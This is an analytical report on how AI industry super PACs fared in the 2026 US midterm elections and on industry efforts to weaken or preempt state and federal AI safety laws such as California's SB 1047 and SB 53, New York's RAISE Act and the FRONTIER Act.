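Few voters pick AI when polls ask for their top issues. Only 3 percent named AI data centers as the country's most important issue in an NBC poll in October, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In a July poll for the news site Puck (2026), 2 percent put AI first and another 2 percent put it second, while 45 percent put the cost of living first or second. AI also got 2 percent in competitive congressional districts in May, according to Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26*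 (2026). The six top concerns that Blaze Media's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) lists from CNN's exit poll, from the economy to crime, add up to 100 percent, so the poll apparently didn't offer AI as an answer.

AI was therefore a common worry but seldom the main one. But even a small group can decide a close race. If 3 percent of voters chose a candidate solely because of data centers, and four-fifths of them chose the candidate who opposed the centers, that candidate's margin would improve by up to 1.8 percentage points. Some voters who name cost of living as their main concern may also be thinking of data centers, which many people blame for higher electricity bills.

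Welcoming a data center would have won a politician few votes. In Pew's survey, 61 percent of voters said they dislike leaders who support building data centers nearby, and 8 percent said they like such leaders. Even among supporters of Republican candidates, 44 percent disliked them and 14 percent liked them.

### AI money on both sides

Investors in AI already had a model for influencing elections without popular support. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, spent nearly $200 million in 2024 to support the industry's allies and oppose its critics, according to Newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική*, a Greek account of reporting by MarketWatch. It helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat skeptical of digital currencies.

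Fairshake ran ads about subjects voters already cared about and said little about cryptocurrency, so it didn't need voters to like the industry. A legislator who sees a colleague lose after opposing cryptocurrency may decide to avoid the subject, even if no voter mentioned it.

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with the same method. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, from HR NEWS, reports that one of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, used to be a Fairshake spokesperson. Its largest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The network has one committee for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. It wants a single national framework of light regulation that would override state AI laws.

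Strategists for the pro-AI super PAC network planned ads on economic opportunity and immigration that might not mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes an early example, which praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "Trump conservative" and referred only to "promoting American technology investment". If the network's donors had believed that voters were grateful for AI, they would have had good reason to say so in the ads.

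Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to support candidates who want stricter rules. The network's nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by late September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own money. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its gifts on election campaigns, as Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. However, a gift for policy work can free other donations for campaigns.

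The election was therefore partly a contest between two groups of people who profit from AI. This counts against the idea that everyone with money in AI will resist safety regulation. Public First also spent more than its rival, so a victory for candidates who favor regulation does not necessarily mean that voters resisted the influence of money.

Meta focused on the states, where legislators had passed most existing AI laws. It announced $65 million for two super PACs, one of them only for California.

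### What the win rates leave out

Most of the congressional candidates backed by each network won, according to Bloomberg's tally after the election. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress, or 85 percent. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own account, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, or 59 percent. When Bloomberg published these figures, news organisations had not yet called two of Leading the Future's races, including the Senate race in Mississippi, so its final total could differ slightly.

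Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it put much of its money into safe seats. For example, a group that backed 40 candidates with a 97 percent chance of winning each and eight with an even chance would expect about 43 of the 48 to win even if its money had no effect. A rival that raised the chances of 17 candidates from 45 to 59 percent each would expect only about 10 of them to win, but two or three of those winners would have lost without its support.

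The published spending totals vary because they cover different things.

| Report | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, in NDTV Profit | At least $54 million and more than $63 million | Leading the Future and Public First over the whole election cycle |
| The Intercept, in Sledge | $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on primaries |
| TechCrunch | $27.4 million | Leading the Future's spending on primaries |
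| Tech Influence Watch | $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats |

The TechCrunch figure comes from UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) gives the figure from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker by the writer Molly White. Stan adds that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election. Including the primaries, it spent about $37 million on congressional races.

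Bloomberg's higher figure is plausible too. Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million by the autumn and had just over $20 million left after the election, which implies it had spent about $55 million. The roughly $17 million difference probably went to state races, staff and general advertising. For example, the network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, which a count of congressional races would leave out.

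### The attack on Alex Bores

Leading the Future made an example of Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI. He was running in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee almost always wins in November. The network started advertising against him in December 2025 and spent more than $8 million in all. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The Intercept analyzed federal records and put the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of those figures.

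Bores lost in June. Some news reports credited the industry with defeating him, but the evidence for this is weak. His supporters in the AI world outspent his opponents by nearly two to one, and he had rivals who could have beaten him anyway. Leading the Future got the result it wanted when a candidate who had written a law it disliked was kept out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, was not an ally of the industry and had also campaigned on AI safety.

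The attack may have had more effect on people who were watching. A state legislator considering an AI law now knows that it could bring $8 million in hostile advertising if she later runs for Congress. Sacha Haworth, head of the watchdog Tech Oversight Project, told WIRED that the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If intimidation works, it is as hard to detect as structural power.

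But two other politicians who worked on state AI laws ran for Congress in 2026 and won with Public First's help. Scott Wiener wrote California's law, and Manny Rutinel was an architect of Colorado's. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign. An ambitious legislator could reasonably conclude from their wins that writing an AI law is good for a career.

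The race also hurt Leading the Future with its own donors. Many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, and Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation, three times what the network had spent on that campaign. He had already given $25 million earlier in the year. In October the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the only prominent Democrat among the network's named donors, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. AI companies depend on a small number of researchers whom rivals would gladly hire, so their employees can restrain their leaders' politics in a way that the staff of most industries can't.

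After the primaries, both networks mostly avoided close races. The Intercept found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Critics of the industry told MarketWatch that candidates no longer wanted Leading the Future's support. The network told TechCrunch that money has more effect in primaries, where many voters don't yet know the candidates. Both explanations may be true, but avoiding such races departed from the model set by Fairshake, which had spent heavily to defeat Brown in a general election.

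### A loss in South Carolina and the votes on data centers

The largest exception was South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, was unexpectedly at risk of losing. In the last weeks of the campaign, American Mission and a related committee called Building the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and promised more protection for children online. Andrews won, and Graham got 46.5 percent of the vote.

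Graham, a Republican, lost in a very Republican state despite nearly $5 million in support, in a bad year for the party. The money arrived because she was already in danger, so her defeat doesn't prove that the spending hurt her. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on a Republican in Montana and one in North Carolina, and both lost.

Voters in some places also voted directly on whether to restrict data centers. The Free Press Journal, citing a count by Ballotpedia and CNBC, reports 41 local measures in 10 states, including 21 in Ohio. Some would ban data centers or pause construction, while others would limit energy use, require a public vote before construction or only advise officials to act. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Other trackers counted slightly different numbers of measures, and some early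 reports came out before all the votes were counted.

No candidate's party or personality affected these votes, so they are better evidence of how voters feel about data centers than any race for Congress. They are weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because opponents had usually already organised in the places that held a vote. But national polls also show opposition. In the NBC exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

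Politicians had noticed public opposition to data centers well before the November election. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centers. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, argued that the pause existed in name only, promised a moratorium and won. Democrats who firmly opposed data centers also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Brown, whom Fairshake had helped defeat two years earlier, won back a Senate seat after attacking his opponent's support for data center tax breaks.

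### Did AI cost the Republicans the election?

Democrats did well almost everywhere in 2026, and they had many advantages besides the issue of data centers. Only 38 percent of voters in CNN's exit poll approved of President Trump, and 39 percent named the economy as their top concern. An unpopular president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections.

Public First's results also suggest that party mattered more than AI policy. According to a count by Fortune, most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. If voters had been punishing candidates specifically for siding with the AI industry, Republicans who supported stricter rules should not have been affected.

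Some evidence connects opposition to data centers with how people vote. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, a Talking Points Memo article by survey researchers, reports their August poll of 1,000 adults. Among those who opposed local data centers, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25 percent for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favor Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But the poll doesn't show which came first. Some people may have turned against data centers because Democratic politicians they already liked had done so.

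Opposition to data centers seldom overcame party loyalty. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that, in exit polls, most Republicans opposed having a new data center in their area but still voted for Republican candidates. Reason adds that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It argues that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so Democrats could no longer distinguish themselves on the issue. Another possible explanation is that candidates in difficult races were more willing to try the message and would have done worse whatever their ads said.

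Opposition to data centers can have little to do with AI itself. Reason says electricity prices are voters' main concern about them, and price rises were already hurting the party in power. But when the researchers in Talking Points Memo asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, only 10 percent singled out utility costs. More people cited the environment (28 percent), quality of life (15 percent), or a broad distrust of AI and its makers (13 percent).

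Anger at billionaires is hard to separate from anger at AI, because some billionaires both own AI companies and fund campaigns. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, spent more than $445 million on the election, about eight times as much as Leading the Future. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mostly to Republicans. Many Democrats attacked the technology industry as a whole, so people could have voted for them because they disliked Musk, feared for their jobs, or both.

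Democrats would probably have won without the AI issue, but it probably added to their margin in some states. Candidates could respond to the issue without knowing exactly how much it would affect the vote. Abbott changed his position months before anyone voted because he expected to lose votes by supporting the industry.

### Which of these worries concern safety?

Towns vote to keep data centers out because of noise, water and land. The developer can build elsewhere, and the model it trains there will be no safer. National limits on computing power could slow the development of more dangerous models, but 40 local victories fall far short of a national limit.

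Polls about AI's dangers show broad support for government action. In an AP-NORC poll from October, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said it of promoting innovation. The question about control mentioned no tradeoff, and few people would say human control is unimportant.

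In a September 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Asking about this tradeoff comes closer to a choice that a legislature faces than asking about support for rules alone, although some respondents may have been thinking mainly of their personal data.

The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked Americans about several dangers from AI, and the share who saw a high risk varied widely: 73 percent for hacking of secure computer systems, 65 percent for the elimination of many jobs, and 33 percent for human extinction. The extinction figure is high for such an extreme outcome, but the hacking figure may matter more politically. Hacking worried majorities in both parties, while 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Safety tests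 also look for cyberattack risks, and AI-enabled attacks had been in the news all year. A legislator could therefore present a testing law as protection against hackers and appeal to many voters who don't expect AI to kill everyone.

The campaign produced a few signs that safety can win votes. Lasher and Bores both ran on it in the same primary, and Rutinel won a seat in Colorado after emphasising his AI laws. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia won easily, and in his victory speech he talked about technology billionaires building bunkers while warning of human extinction. But all four are Democrats, and some ran in places where a Democrat would have won anyway. No poll has shown that many voters would abandon a candidate over model testing alone.

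### Can money still buy silence or access?

Leading the Future's spending may benefit its donors even if voters dislike AI. Many of the candidates it backed in safe seats had said little about AI before, and voters can't reward or punish them for a position they haven't taken. The donors have still helped people who will spend years voting on AI laws, and who may at least agree to meet with them out of gratitude.

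Access to politicians doesn't guarantee their agreement. After the network spent more than $2 million on ads supporting Donalds, he endorsed state AI regulation, which its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the congressional candidates it supported most, called for federal guardrails. But Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, said he was concerned about AI and then stressed that federal legislation must preserve American innovation, which is close to the network's position. Panetta may have already held this view, which could be why the network chose him.

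Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Joe Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's spending. He is probably right about public votes on well-known bills, but less likely to be right about a committee meeting on how long a test must last, or about a member whose seat is so safe that she could lose it only in a primary. Leading the Future spent most of its campaign money on primaries and has said it will spend again in 2028.

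Blocking a law is also easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, as the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election, so 41 senators can stop a safety law that most voters want. But Leading the Future's main goal, a federal law that overrides state AI laws, needs 60 votes too, and if Congress passes nothing, the state laws remain in force.

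## Has the industry stopped or weakened AI safety laws in the United States?

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI safety law, so most fights over binding rules have taken place in the states. Since 2024, AI companies and their allies have asked state legislators to change bills, governors to veto them, and Congress and the president to override state laws. They helped defeat one ambitious bill and saw the strictest requirements removed from others, but Congress has so far refused to override the states.

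| Bill | Main duties | Who took sides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plans, outside audits, ability to shut models down | Google, Meta, OpenAI and investors opposed it | Governor vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Published safety plans, incident reports | Trade groups opposed it, Anthropic backed it | Law, without audits |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Safety plans, incident reports, at first a ban on unreasonably risky releases | Trade groups and investors opposed it, Anthropic backed it | Law, without the ban |
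| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Published safety and child protection plans, incident reports | The White House opposed it | Died in the state senate |
| Colorado AI Act (2024, rewritten 2026) | Steps to prevent discrimination by AI | xAI and the Justice Department sued | Weaker law replaced it |
| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | A broad set of AI rules | CCIA, the technology trade group, asked for a veto | Law |
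| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Safety rules with annual outside audits | Anthropic backed it | Law |

### How SB 1047 changed

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train, and models altered at a cost of over $10 million, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a cyberattack that caused more than $500 million in damage or mass deaths from a weapon. They would also have had to write a safety plan that covered testing, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut down every copy of a model under their control.

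The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and Microsoft sent legislators long letters about the bill, and that opponents concentrated on its testing requirements and other safety provisions. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it supported federal regulation and warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted that the bill would reduce investment and weaken the United States' position. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* called the requirements premature and cited a forecast that generative AI would contribute $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. If valuable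 AI creates resistance to safety regulation, we would expect arguments like this one, which use the technology's total value as a reason to reject a rule about its dangers.

Some Democrats in Congress made the same case. Nancy Pelosi urged Governor Gavin Newsom not to sign the bill, according to Fortune (2024). Representative Zoe Lofgren warned in a letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, as Meta had recently withheld some from Europe. The bill covered any developer that did business in the state, so a company could not have escaped it by incorporating elsewhere, and withholding models would have meant giving up Californian customers.

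In August 2024 Wiener made many amendments to the bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for a group that supported it, describes them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The most important amendment allowed the attorney general to seek penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under the earlier version, the attorney general could have sued at once if, for example, a developer promised to test a model for its ability to help make biological weapons and then skipped the test.

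Anthropic had asked for this change in a July letter, which listed "broad pre-harm enforcement" among the provisions legislators should remove or modify. Brookings confirms that the company requested the change and judges that it greatly weakened the bill's protections. Anthropic had a reason besides its own costs. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), the company thought detailed official guidance, backed by penalties before any harm, was too inflexible for such a new technology. It gave the bill cautious support after the amendments.

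Wiener made some of the other amendments in response to false claims about the bill. Opponents said developers would have to prove that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe. The bill then required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Wiener nevertheless replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", a standard courts have applied for centuries. Brookings thinks the false claim probably contributed to the change, which made the bill less demanding but easier to predict. Opponents also said developers could go to prison for honest mistakes in their safety plans, because a false statement would be perjury. Perjury requires a deliberate lie, but Wiener removed that penalty too.

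Other critics had found real faults in the bill, including that one version would have left a developer responsible for its model no matter how much someone else later altered it. The amendments made the $10 million limit permanent, so anyone who spent more than that altering a model would become responsible for the result. Wiener also dropped a proposed new agency, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing one.

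The amendments also made some duties stricter. They required developers to publish redacted safety plans and audit reports, and they subjected auditors to binding rules and to penalties for misrepresentation. Counting amendments would be a poor way to measure the industry's influence, because some helped the public and others corrected mistakes.

### Why did Newsom veto it?

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be equally dangerous. He also wanted rules to depend on how people use a model, for example in critical decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said that a California-only approach might be justified if it was based on evidence.

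A weakness in his argument is that if small models are dangerous too, the obvious remedy is to cover them as well, since exempting the large ones protects nobody. The blogger thezvi adds in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that a rule about uses is hard to enforce once a dangerous model exists, because the developer cannot control what every user does with it.

Supporters of the bill blamed the tech industry's money for the veto. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, said the veto showed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Transformer's commentary *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* says that Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist close to Newsom, and that Ron Conway, the venture capitalist who later gave to the super PAC Leading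 the Future, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. These connections show that opponents had access to the governor, but he may already have agreed with them.

Newsom's decision a year later to sign SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, is better evidence. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its coverage doesn't depend on how people use the model. If his objection to a size threshold had been decisive in 2024, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well.

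Two things had changed in between. SB 53 required much less of developers, with no shutdown requirement, no duty of reasonable care and no annual audit. Newsom also had the expert advice he had said he wanted, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. So in 2024 he may have objected to the burden on companies, the lack of evidence, or both. But the report described outside assessment favorably, so it does not explain why SB 53 has no audits. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final votes. Trade groups had opposed the bill, but the timing alone does not prove that their opposition led to the change.

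### What New York dropped and Illinois restored

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No other state came as close to having the power to block releases. Trade groups and investors opposed the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

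Matching California's law lets a company write one safety plan for both states, which is a benefit whether or not it raises profits. But California had no ban on risky releases, so matching its law meant dropping New York's ban, the state's strongest protection. A legislator who cared only about consistency could have asked California to adopt the ban instead. Hochul's choice therefore favored the industry, whatever her reasons.

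However, Illinois's SB 315 (2026) requires annual outside audits, a requirement that had been dropped from SB 53 within the previous year. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) identifies SB 315 as the only one of the three state laws to require them.

### Pressure from Washington on Utah and Colorado

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to manage technology sales at Google, proposed HB 286 in 2026. A Republican administration opposed the bill, which would have required developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans, publish child protection plans for popular chatbots that children might use, and report safety incidents within 15 days. It would also have let employees sue if their employer punished them for exposing problems.

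The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the senate. The word "unfixable" suggests that the White House objected to Utah regulating developers at all, since it could have requested amendments to particular clauses.

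Fiefia still defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June, with 69.5 percent of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, and Utah legislators are considering adding mandatory audits. The letter may have delayed a mild law and led to a stricter one.

Pressure was more successful in Colorado, but it was against a different kind of rule. The state's 2024 AI Act was meant mainly to prevent discrimination when companies use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based largely on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important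 safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The lawsuits gave Colorado a reason to settle the matter quickly, but Governor Polis had wanted a weaker law from the start. When he signed the original in 2024, he published his reservations and asked legislators to revise it. They had already postponed it once before the lawsuits. The industry, the federal government and the governor all wanted a weaker law, and any two of them might have been enough to get one.

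In May 2026, the industry group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, warning that it would add to a fragmented set of state rules. Lamont signed the bill anyway, Broadband Breakfast reports. The industry had some reason to expect a veto, because he had resisted earlier AI bills in the state.

### Three attempts to override the states

Federal preemption would let the industry block AI laws in every state at once. The first serious attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which House Republicans put into a budget bill in 2025. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That margin exaggerates the opposition. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it because a compromise had collapsed and he had already lost.

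Congress also left a similar ban out of the annual defense bill at the end of the year. President Trump had cited growth, rivalry with China, and "DEI ideology" in AI models as reasons for the ban, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025).

Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition from governors and legislators in both parties. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said an executive order could not block states from acting.

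So far the order has not deterred the largest states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Connecticut and Illinois passed their laws the following year. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that some state AI laws are already invalid because they conflict with federal rules. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. None of these federal measures is a statute, so a court could reject the administration's theory.

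In a framework it gave Congress on March 20, 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a remarkable shift among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. In early June Trump signed an order that set up federal reviews of new frontier models, which companies could decline. This partly fits the rival explanation in the early literature, that disbelief in the danger was the obstacle to regulation, but officials who had come to believe in the danger still chose a voluntary measure.

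On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to news reports, it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty, whereas Illinois requires outside audits by law. The accord could help by making good practice normal before a law requires it, but it could also give legislators an excuse to do nothing.

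Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge warned of the second possibility in "Anti-Regulatory AI" (2025). They argue that companies can present their own evaluations and safety techniques in ways that lead regulators to rely on voluntary standards the industry controls. The accord is a plausible example, but that does not establish that Congress would have passed a binding law if the companies had refused to sign.

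### The FRONTIER Act and the fight over a ceiling

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI bill. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire a licensed auditor every six months. In return, it would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

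Much of the resistance to the draft came from people who wanted more regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that unions, consumer groups and AI safety groups objected to the preemption, while two technology trade groups supported the draft. More than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). The White House, by contrast, was skeptical because it disliked strict requirements on companies (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026).

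The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills and introduced the safety part on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows that the bill went further than any state law in one respect, by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or release of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary renewed it with new findings. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue that had spent at least $10 billion on AI would also need an independent organisation to assess them continuously. That organisation would have to report any imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours.

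The preemption now covered only new duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, but these are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which the summary names as targets. The preemption also no longer had a three-year limit. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, pointed out that state laws would lose their force immediately, while the new market for auditors would take years to develop.

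On November 19, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed floor preemption instead. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. If Congress required incident reports within 15 days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but would lose it under a ceiling. Somebody would still have to decide which state laws are "more protective", which would be difficult if a law had stricter audits but slower reporting than the federal one.

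The change also removes most of what the industry wanted from preemption, because companies would again face different rules in different states. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte has not signed on to the new version, and Trahan may proceed without him. The new text would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. At a conference on December 1, 2026, Fiefia said he was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect one either.

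### Why is blocking easier than passing?

A federal bill usually has to pass a House committee, the full House, a Senate committee and the full Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes. Both chambers then have to agree on the same text, and the president has to sign it. If a safety bill had an independent 70 percent chance at each of these six stages, its chance of becoming law would be 0.7^6, or about 12 percent. Opponents could cut that to 6 percent by halving the bill's chance at one stage, while supporters who made one stage certain would raise it only to 17 percent. Real stages are not independent, since a popular bill does better at all of them, but opponents can still choose where to concentrate their effort.

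A weak federal response doesn't prove that companies prevented a stronger one, because the legislative process is slow even without organised opponents. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved its share of the 11 bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

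The November election made it easier to pass an AI safety law in the House, but the Senate or the president could still block one. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If Trump vetoes a bill, Congress can override him with two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, that would take 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators in addition to all the Democrats. A president who favors light regulation can therefore stop a safety law with the support of only 34 senators.

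The same obstacles protect state laws from preemption. The 2025 moratorium failed even though it was in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

Under a federal ceiling, these obstacles would help the industry. If Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act and its audits proved too weak, the states could not strengthen them. Safety advocates would need Congress to act again, which the industry could prevent with the support of a minority of senators. Safety advocates therefore have good reason to fight over preemption even when the federal duties look strict, and companies have good reason to accept some strict duties in exchange for it.

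### What do lobbying records and research add?

Federal disclosure records show that AI companies' lobbying spending grew rapidly from small sums. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic went from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta reported about $24 million in 2024, but much of that concerned privacy, competition and other issues besides AI. The reports list the bills a company discussed, but not its position or how much it spent on each. They also leave out lobbying in the states, where the main safety bills were. Like campaign contributions, these sums are tiny compared with what the companies have at stake, and they don't measure how much influence a donor's phone call has.

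For "How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?" (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too much. Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the interviews. Advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9.

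These numbers measure how often experts raised a subject, not how much influence each method has. Seventeen people cannot represent everyone who works on AI policy, and people who study capture may be quicker to see it. The interviews are mainly useful for suggesting where to look for the industry's influence. If agenda-setting matters most, a study of amendments and votes will miss much of it.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined one public channel, comments sent to federal agencies. It covered 2,664 substantial comments from companies, universities, civil society groups and others in 40 proceedings on AI. The researchers used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical information, their comments should have contained more citations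 than those from other groups. Adjusted for length, comments from businesses contained less evidence overall, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. This conclusion is narrow because they counted citations and did not test whether agencies followed the advice, and a company that can explain its model to an official in person has less need for citations. The earlier research they review is mixed. Some studies find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, while a study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change in the binding text.

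### How much can we trace to the industry?

The change to SB 1047's enforcement comes closest to the standard that Carpenter and Moss set for proving capture. Anthropic asked for a specific change, and Wiener made it, which weakened the bill. People still dispute whether the earlier version would have served the public better. Anthropic's argument about inflexible rules could be right, and Wiener may have preferred a weaker bill with some industry support to a stronger one that failed.

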